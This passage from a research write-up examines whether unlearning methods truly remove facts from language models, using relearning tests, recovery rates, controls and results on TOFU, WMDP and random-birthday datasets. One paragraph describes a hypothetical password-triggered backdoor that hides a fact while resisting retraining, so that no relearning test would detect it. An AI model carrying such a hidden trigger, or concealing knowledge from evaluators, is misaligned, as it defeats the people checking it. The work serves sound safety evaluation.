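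Each dataset had 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and the results are averages of two runs with different test facts. The three unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain objective, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options. The main results come from models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

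To summarise the results, Deeb and Roger define

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format doesn't count as recovery. On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

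The 88% recovery rate includes points that a model could earn by guessing, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the facts survived. A model that only guessed would score 25%, which would be a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scored 70%. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

Retraining brought back much of the forgotten material even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the facts remained in the model.

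### Calibrating the test

A relearning test should recover no facts from a model that never learned them. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the Random Birthdays dataset, its best score on the test facts was 31.2%. This was the highest of 36 scores, from six learning rates with six passes through the data each. Picking the highest could raise a guesser's score from 25% to around 30% by luck, so 31.2% is not evidence that learning some birthdays helps a model predict others.

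The test should also detect facts that are definitely there. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid facts by design. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient ascent to the second half, which left the weights that had learned the birthdays unchanged. The retain set contained other random birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's.

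Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the remaining forgotten ones to 83%. The test can therefore uncover hidden facts even when only some are hidden.

This artificial case has a simple layout, with all the facts in one half of the model and all the blocking in the other. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering one fact would not help uncover the others.

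### Birthdays that did not come back

In an early version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported that they could recover the random birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on incorrect answers, but remained high for RMU. The results for facts from pretraining stayed the same.

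A rate below 35% is about what a model that had never seen the birthdays would have, which is 31% if the original model answered every question correctly. As far as this test can show, two simple methods removed the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of extra training makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The model with frozen layers had learned the same kind of random birthdays, and retraining it on some brought back others, as it did after RMU. This counts against another possible explanation, that the model memorises each birthday in isolation, so retraining on some can't affect the others. Exact years of historical events also came back, although they seem fairly isolated too.

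Facts from pretraining may also be easier to infer from what the model is supposed to keep. Someone who has forgotten when Juan Carlos became king can work it out from Franco's death in November 1975. Deeb and Roger chose facts they thought were practically impossible to infer, but this is hard to guarantee for real history. Some of the recovery on Years could therefore come from inference, which is impossible for the birthday of a random name.

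Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar gap in models that handle both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks, which they had taught the models through extra training. During unlearning with NPO, scores on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real material fell much more slowly.

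They also offer a proof that the two cases differ. For facts added by extra training, a perfect solution exists, since the weights from before that training lack the facts and have lost nothing else. For facts from pretraining, they show under certain assumptions that

$$\text{loss of other knowledge}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the score on the forgotten facts has to fall, and the other letters are constants from the assumptions. The right-hand side is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so the cost is certain only when the model has to forget enough. The proof also doesn't show that an unlearning method will find the perfect solution for added facts, only that there is one to find.

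How often a fact appears in the training data may explain part of the gap. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on invented biographies, the biographies that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. OLMo-7B showed the same trend for facts from its pretraining. A private person named only a few times in the training data may therefore resemble the invented authors more than a king of Spain does.

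### What this means for TOFU

TOFU also adds its facts by extra training, so a method that removes Abilov's biography might only hide facts the model learned in pretraining. The choice of test set can change which method looks best. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports that ordinary unlearning methods seem to do better on facts added by extra training, while methods that rewrite individual facts do better on facts learned in pretraining.

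Failure on TOFU is more informative than success. A method that can't remove a few biographies learned in a short round of training probably won't remove facts that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. So the results of attention smoothing on WMDP and on real people are more relevant than its higher scores on TOFU.

However, Deeb and Roger found the effect with only one dataset, and even with that dataset, RMU failed to remove the facts. TOFU may make removal look easier than it is, but extra training doesn't make facts easy for every method to remove.

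### Sentences of the same form

Harmless training can bring back forgotten material, and many researchers had assumed that the training text had to be about the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the sentences matters more. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors, then checked whether it could still name them from details such as a date and place of birth. For one question, it had to name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as the person born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956.

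They retrained the model once on other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born, and once on questions that asked for different authors' full names in almost the same words as the test questions. The table shows how many of the forgotten names returned in one of their comparisons, along with results for a model never trained on the ten authors.

| Training steps | Other facts, same authors | Names of other authors | Never-trained model, either set |
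|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With so few authors, each name changes the rate by about ten points, but the contrast is large. Questions about the wrong authors restored most of the names, while questions about the right authors restored none, even though they contained the authors' names. A model that practises giving Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace doesn't necessarily get better at giving his name from his birthplace.

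Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases in TOFU's answers. Many answers begin with words like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning made these words much less likely but affected the names less. Training on other authors' names brought the phrases back, and the model then produced the forgotten names again. When given the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, without any retraining.

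Sentence form, rather than shared topic, may therefore explain why the training brought the names back. In either case, the unlearned model's weights must still have held the names, because the never-trained model got the same training and named nobody.

The choice of retraining data matters more when a test recovers nothing. An experimenter who had retrained the model only on other facts about the ten authors would have recovered no names and might have concluded that they had been removed. Models trained to refuse, with "I don't know" replies or DPO, were the most fragile and recovered almost fully within a few steps of training on similar sentences.

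Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, retraining no longer restored any names. That result alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because they retrained on the same questions as before, which were now less similar to the forget set. On a scale where identical sentences score 1, their similarity had dropped from 0.45 to 0.22, and questions scoring 0.23 had restored nothing in the first experiment. But supplying the opening phrase also stopped working, which is better evidence that the model had forgotten the names themselves.

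Varied wording might also help explain why Deeb and Roger couldn't recover the birthdays in one of their datasets, since they too had GPT-4o write several versions of each fact for unlearning. It can't explain why results differed between their datasets, because they also varied the wording of facts from pretraining.

In a further experiment, the model unlearned trivia about Harry Potter that it had learned in pretraining. Training it on questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is, sometimes brought its scores back to their original level. Training it on paragraphs about Harry had little effect, even though they answered five of the ten test questions at least in part. But a language model graded the answers on how well they addressed the question, and some questions were open-ended, such as "What is the ultimate message of the Harry Potter series?" A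 model that had only started answering trivia questions again, without recovering the unlearned facts, could score well on these.

### Recovery through school arithmetic

Training on a different subject is a cleaner test, since it can't teach the forgotten material. An independent researcher trained six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned the biology in WMDP on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The ILU versions in the table were trained with an added penalty meant to make unlearning survive later training.

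| Unlearning method | Biology, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain objective | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

All six biology scores rose. For gradient ascent, general knowledge rose just as much, so the training may have repaired a broken model. General repair doesn't explain the other five increases. The most striking was RMU's, where training on arithmetic problems restored nearly all of the lost biology accuracy while general knowledge declined slightly.

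A higher multiple-choice score does not necessarily mean that a model has recovered knowledge. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may reflect a change in which answer letter they favoured. The researcher also restored the two RMU models' accuracy by removing a single direction from their hidden states, then read what the models wrote about the questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of these responses in one model and 47% in the other gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option or failed to support it. A smaller check after the arithmetic training showed a similar pattern, but it was not blinded.

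These percentages are partly due to unlearning, which had left both models bad at explaining any answer. Even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the responses held up. Recovered answers were less reliable than these by only 23 and 13 percentage points.

### Why slow relearning is not proof of removal

Slow relearning can also mislead, because a method may make a model harder to train without removing any knowledge. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that changing the structure of a model's weights can slow its training, but that this protection has limits. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the goal of unlearning, so slow relearning is weaker as independent evidence that its method worked.

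Deeb and Roger ran their test on a model that another team had designed to resist further training. When they tried a wide range of training settings, its accuracy rose as high as the original model's did with the same training. If they had tried only one setting, they could have mistaken the model's resistance to training for removal of the knowledge.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become worse at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not All Change Is Damage*, in a method that simulates relearning. The method trains a temporary copy of the model on the forgotten answers and records how the copy's weights change. It then trains the real model to keep the answers suppressed even after the same change to its own weights. At the same time, it keeps the real model's predictions on the retain set close to a reference model's.

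The method penalises everything the model learns, including harmless things, if the reference stays as it was before the change, but only the side effects of the defence if the reference undergoes the same change. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU. Relearning used a tenth of the forget set, and overlap was measured against correct answers to the remaining questions. The new task was sorting news articles by topic.

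| Defence | Overlap after relearning | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Fixed reference | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| Fixed reference, triple weight | 9.7 | 74.4 |
| Updated reference | 25.0 | 85.2 |
| Updated reference, triple weight | 11.3 | 84.6 |

The fixed reference resisted relearning slightly more than the updated reference, but it also made the model worse at learning a harmless task (last column). The updated reference gave almost the same resistance without this side effect, so most of the resistance doesn't come from a general inability to learn.

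That still isn't evidence of removal. The method trains the model to suppress the answers even after a simulated change, and either deletion or a stronger block would achieve this. An overlap of about 10% also suggests avoidance or damage more than a lack of knowledge, because Llama-2-7B, though a different model, scored 36% before it had seen the biographies.

If a developer trained a model to give Abilov's birthday only when the prompt contained a secret password, and also found a way to make the model very hard to retrain, nobody without the password could recover the date. No relearning test would detect it, yet the weights would still contain it. Slow relearning is more convincing evidence that knowledge is absent from the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, because the filtering is a separate reason to think the models never learned it.

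### Controls for a convincing test

Nobody has yet published a test of this kind for attention smoothing. Existing experiments suggest that it should use both facts from pretraining, such as historical dates, and random birthdays. The dates are closer to what people want removed, but the birthdays are impossible to infer, and experimenters can easily train a matching model that has never seen them.

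The experimenter would make the smoothed student unlearn all the birthdays, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. The original model, a model that never learned the birthdays and a model built to hide them would get the same retraining and test. If the test doesn't recover the remaining birthdays from the model built to hide them, failing to recover them from the student is only weak evidence that the student's knowledge was removed.

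Experimenters should retrain the model on several kinds of text, including sentences that resemble the forget set and material on an unrelated subject. They should give each kind the same number of steps and a proper search over training settings, and record scores throughout, because recovery can peak early and then fade. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the training in an earlier benchmark, most of the apparent advantage of same-topic text disappeared. Comparisons between unlearning methods should also start from equal accuracy on the forgotten facts, as in one of Xiao and colleagues' checks.

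The experimenter could detect resistance to training by teaching every model a new set of invented birthdays and measuring how quickly each one learns them. A general knowledge test would show whether retraining had repaired general damage to the student model. Asking for written answers would show whether correct multiple-choice answers reflect more than a preference for a letter.

If the student then named many more of the untrained birthdays than the model that had never seen them, smoothing would only have hidden those birthdays. If it did no better than that model but learned the fresh birthdays just as fast, the simplest explanation would be that the old ones were gone, although they could still be hidden in a way that retraining can't reverse.
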